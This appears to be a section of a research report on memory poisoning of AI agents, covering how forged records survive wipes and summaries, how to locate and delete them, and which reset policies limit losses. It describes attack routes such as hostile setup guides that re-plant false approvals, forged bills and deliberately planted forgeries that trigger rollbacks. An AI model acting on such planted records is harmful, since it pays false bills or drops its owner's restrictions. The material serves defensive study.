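An attacker can keep influencing an agent after its memory is wiped. The forged claim may survive in a summary or saved procedure that the wipe missed, and the attacker still remembers which wordings worked. Negev, who reworded the holidays in Ash's constitution until Ash complied, could have reused the successful wordings after any wipe.

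The source of the forgery may also survive a wipe. If an agent's project files point to a hostile setup guide, the agent will probably read the guide again and may save the same false approval. Only the first infection takes the attacker any effort, so $k$ in the game is zero from then on, and no schedule of wipes is frequent enough. The owner has to remove or block the source before resetting the agent.

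### Claims that do not fade

A false claim can survive when an agent repeatedly summarises its own summaries. In *Compaction Laundering*, Dabirsiaghi compacted poisoned histories five times in a row, running 54 such chains, 18 for each of three harnesses' summarising instructions. In every chain, a claim that was in the first summary was still in the fifth. In 52 chains, the summaries also did not change whether they attributed the claim to the user.

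The text changed in every round, so the models weren't simply copying the old summary. But the rounds followed one another directly, so the test doesn't show what would happen to a claim after weeks of new work. It does suggest that the first summary matters most. With the harness pi, 28% of the planted claims were missing from the first summary, and none came back later.

A correction made in conversation may not last, because the false record stays in the agent's memory. *From Storage to Steering* (2026) describes a test in which a user tells the agent about the mistake but doesn't delete the record. The attack succeeds if the agent later returns to the planted rule. An owner who corrects an agent should therefore also look for the record behind the mistake.

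### Finding the record

Before deleting a forged record, the owner has to realise that the memory is at fault. In an example from Ahad and colleagues, a company retrains its model instead, and the problem stops for one reporting cycle and then returns.

Research on recovery also focuses more on the model than on stored memory. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) counts 112 of 435 works as dealing with recovery, but almost all are about removing information from a model's parameters. Only a few are about deleting a memory and everything derived from it.

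Ahad and colleagues offer a better diagnostic method, based on counterfactual testing. It checks whether the agents would have behaved differently without a particular record. The method identified the responsible record 87.5% of the time and raised no false alarms. A rival method that examines the text of records found none of the forgeries in 25 scenarios, which is unsurprising because the forgeries were written to look like real policies.

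With so few scenarios, a false-alarm rate of several per cent could easily have gone unnoticed. Such tests can also fail when several forged records support one another. If two records both report that the owner approved a supplier, removing either one alone may change nothing, so a method that tests them one at a time could clear both.

Counterfactual testing also requires the old memory. Wiping that memory destroys the evidence along with the forged records, so the owner should first save a copy where the agent can't read it.

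### Deleting the record and its copies

Deleting a known forgery can work well. When Gao and colleagues removed the false record from the store and ran retrieval again, over 90% of the responses it had corrupted became clean. But they knew which record to delete, and an agent that has worked with a false record for weeks may also have spread its contents to summaries, plans and other records.

*A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) treats deleting a stored record and rebuilding a clean running state as separate tests. Yao, Wei and colleagues (2026) ran the second kind of test in *Forgetting Without Restarting*. Their agents read an item, such as a home address, and used it in answers, summaries or plans before the researchers tried to make them forget it. After the stored record was deleted, the item still appeared in the agent's later answers or actions in 86–100% of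 cases, depending on the benchmark, as often as when the researchers did nothing.

One of their experiments tests something close to a cancelled commitment. An agent learned that the user wanted to avoid one of two similar providers. The user then withdrew that preference, and the agent had to choose between the two. The table shows how often the agent still avoided the provider across 30 scenarios, each run with the options in both orders.

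| What the researchers did | Agent avoided the provider |
|---|---:|
| Nothing | 100% |
| Deleted the stored record | 100% |
| Told the agent to forget | 100% |
| Removed the original text but kept later summaries and plans | 80% |
| Replayed the session from the point where the preference came in | 32% |
| Reran the whole session without the preference | 32% |

The last row shows the natural rate for an agent that never saw the preference. The agent did not state the withdrawn preference as its reason in any of the runs, so an owner who searched its answers for the preference would have concluded that the agent had forgotten it.

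The replay method restores a saved state from just before the item arrived and then repeats the later steps without it. If the item arrived at step $\tau$ of a session with $T$ steps, this takes

$$T-\tau+1$$

steps. An item that arrived at step 90 of 100 requires 11 steps. Yao and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee an exact result with fewer, unless it can tell which later work the item influenced.

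Replay recomputed 133 tokens (the word fragments that models process) on average, compared with 1,235 for a complete rerun. Ordinary caching alone achieved much of this saving by reusing the computation for the unchanged early part of the session, which reduced the rerun to 202 tokens.

The experiments used small open models with seven or eight billion parameters, and the software had the item's arrival time. Two limits of replay matter more for agreements. It can't reverse a payment or any other action outside the agent, and it reuses the messages people sent during the original session, even if they would have answered the replayed agent differently. If a supplier replied to an order based on a forged approval, the replayed agent would see a reply to an order it had never placed.

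Information can survive deletion even when no complete copy is left. In *AfterDeleteBench* (Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues, 2026), a single question recovered a deleted secret from an agent's memory in about two-thirds of cases, and never from matching agents that hadn't seen the secret. When only separate pieces of the secret and a public rule for combining them remained, three small models rebuilt it exactly in 62–99% of cases. A forged agreement might survive in the same way, with the supplier's name in one note, the amount in another and the bank account in a third.

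A memory system can avoid this if it records which entries came from which sources. Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *MEMOREPAIR*, tested what happens after somebody deletes or corrects a source, or after a tool changes. In six existing memory systems, 69.8–94.3% of the affected entries stayed in use. In their own system, none did, because it withdraws everything derived from the old source before rebuilding what it can from the remaining evidence.

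That zero follows from the design if the record of sources is complete. The system was much less successful at rebuilding after deletions. It restored only 22.4% of the entries that might have been recoverable on one benchmark and 5.1% on the other. The tests also didn't include an attacker, and a forger could try to hide where an entry came from.

### Removing the forgery without losing the rest

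Ideally, an owner would remove the forgery and keep everything else. *MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a payment instruction that is valid only until 30 June. The agent saves the payment details without the date, and in July it sends money to an old account. The repair should remove the outdated rule but keep the supplier's other preferences.

Chen and colleagues planted false memories in 310 cases and then asked the agents to clean up their memory, without telling them which entry was false. They tested 24 combinations of harness, memory system and model. On average, the agents removed or neutralised the false memory in 86.3% of the cases where it had been stored. They kept all the genuine memories that the test required in only 62.5%, and they did both in 56.1%.

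In about 30% of cases, then, the agent removed the false memory but damaged genuine ones. An owner who only checked that the forgery was gone would count these cases as successes, although the agent might have lost a real agreement.

The success rate depended heavily on the harness. With OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the A-MEM memory system, the agent completed both parts of the repair in 93.3% of cases in OpenClaw and 24.0% in Hermes. Chen and colleagues ran each case once per combination, and the model they used as judge agreed with two human reviewers about 91% of the time, but neither limitation could plausibly explain a gap that large.

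The clean-up test ends with an inspection of the store, so it doesn't count forgeries that come back when the agent rereads the source. *memorywire* (2026) reports results from PurgeBench, a benchmark by the same developers that does test whether false entries come back. It contains 30 planted entries, and doing nothing or wiping everything scores zero. The best of seven methods, which deletes all entries from untrusted sources, scored 0.64. A set of detectors for suspicious content scored 0.036.

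No automatic method could remove a hostile instruction from a genuine record without destroying the genuine part too. Likewise, if a forger changes the agreed price in a real order from 50 to 99, deleting the record removes the order along with the false price. The developers' tool sets such records aside for review by a person, who could then ask the supplier for its copy.

### What the agent loses

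In the FlipIt illustration, every wipe costs the same. In practice, frequent wipes would also change which agreements the agent can make. If suppliers expect payment after 30 days and the agent's owner wipes its memory every eight days, the agent will forget nearly every debt before it falls due. Suppliers who know this will demand payment in advance or refuse to deal with the agent.

A reset also erases the agent's memory of what other people owe it. A dishonest customer who knew when resets happened could place an order just before one and then deny having placed it.

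Wiping the trade log also exposes the trading agent to the money pump again. Even if the agent refuses to buy back what it has given up, a patient trader can take another 2 after each wipe. With a wipe every eight days, the agent can lose about 90 a year, most of the 100 it started with.

A lost restriction could be more dangerous than a lost promise. In Dabirsiaghi's test, agents without an instruction to leave a certain folder alone usually planned to edit the files in it. An agent that lost such an instruction would probably go back to editing those files, with nothing in its memory to show that it shouldn't.

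Keeping everything in memory can also weaken an agent's restrictions. Al-Tawaha and colleagues think that safety instructions influence an agent somewhat less as other text accumulates alongside them, and that routine work with sensitive files makes handling passwords seem normal. Occasionally clearing old notes may therefore make an agent safer, as long as its restrictions are stored elsewhere and reloaded at the start of every session.

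### Four reset policies

The owner could keep all of the agent's memory, wipe it on a schedule, roll it back after detecting a forgery, or wipe only the working notes and keep an authenticated list of the agent's commitments. A small invented example shows how timing affects each policy.

The agent makes genuine agreements on days 3 and 6, each worth 20 when the agent carries it out on day 12. On day 5, an attacker plants a forged bill for 200. The scheduled wipe is on day 8. The owner detects the forgery on day 9, and the latest saved copy is from day 4. The table excludes the cost of checks and copies, and assumes that nobody acts on the detection under the first policy.

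| Policy | Genuine agreements kept | Result if the forged bill is due on day 7 | Result if it is due on day 10 |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Keep everything | Both | −160 | −160 |
| Wipe on schedule | Neither | −200 | 0 |
| Roll back on detection | The first | −180 | 20 |
| Wipe notes, keep authenticated list | Both | 40 | 40 |

Keeping all of the agent's memory works better than a wipe or a rollback when the forged bill is due on day 7. The agent has already paid the bill by the time the owner resets it, so the reset only loses genuine agreements. The ranking changes when the bill is due on day 10, because the resets then happen before the payment.

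Rolling back on detection is the least wasteful kind of reset if detection is quick and reliable. The owner would lose only the memories recorded after the last clean copy, and could recover some of them by asking the other parties. But many of the forgeries in earlier sections got past detection filters. Detecting a forgery also doesn't reveal how old it is, which the owner needs to know to choose a clean copy.

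An attacker can also misuse an automatic rollback. It could plant an obvious forgery to make the owner's software restore an old copy, which would delete every agreement made since. A customer who wanted to escape a recent order would have a motive to do this. The software should therefore isolate the suspicious record first, and roll back only after comparing the saved copy with the agreements that would be lost.

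The fourth policy does best in the example because it doesn't depend on timing. The forged bill isn't on the list, so the agent never pays it. The evidence for this policy is indirect, since it combines a reset with the signatures and ledgers tested separately in earlier experiments. The policy also doesn't protect informal promises that nobody adds to the list, and the agent would still be at risk if an attacker could delete entries.

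Besides unpaid bills, the list should include the owner's standing restrictions, so that they survive every wipe. It should also include completed payments and trades, or the agent might pay a genuine bill twice or start trading in circles again. False preferences and invented facts don't belong on the list, and wiping the working notes removes them as long as the wipe also covers summaries and saved procedures.

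Such a list also makes wiping less costly, which van Dijk and colleagues identify as the best way for a defender to gain an advantage. If the agent keeps its agreements, a wipe might cost 10 instead of 100. Wiping would then take 1.25% of the agent's value if done every eight days, 2.5% if done every four days, and 10% if done daily. Daily wiping would deter an attacker who sees every wipe, as long as an attack costs more than 100.
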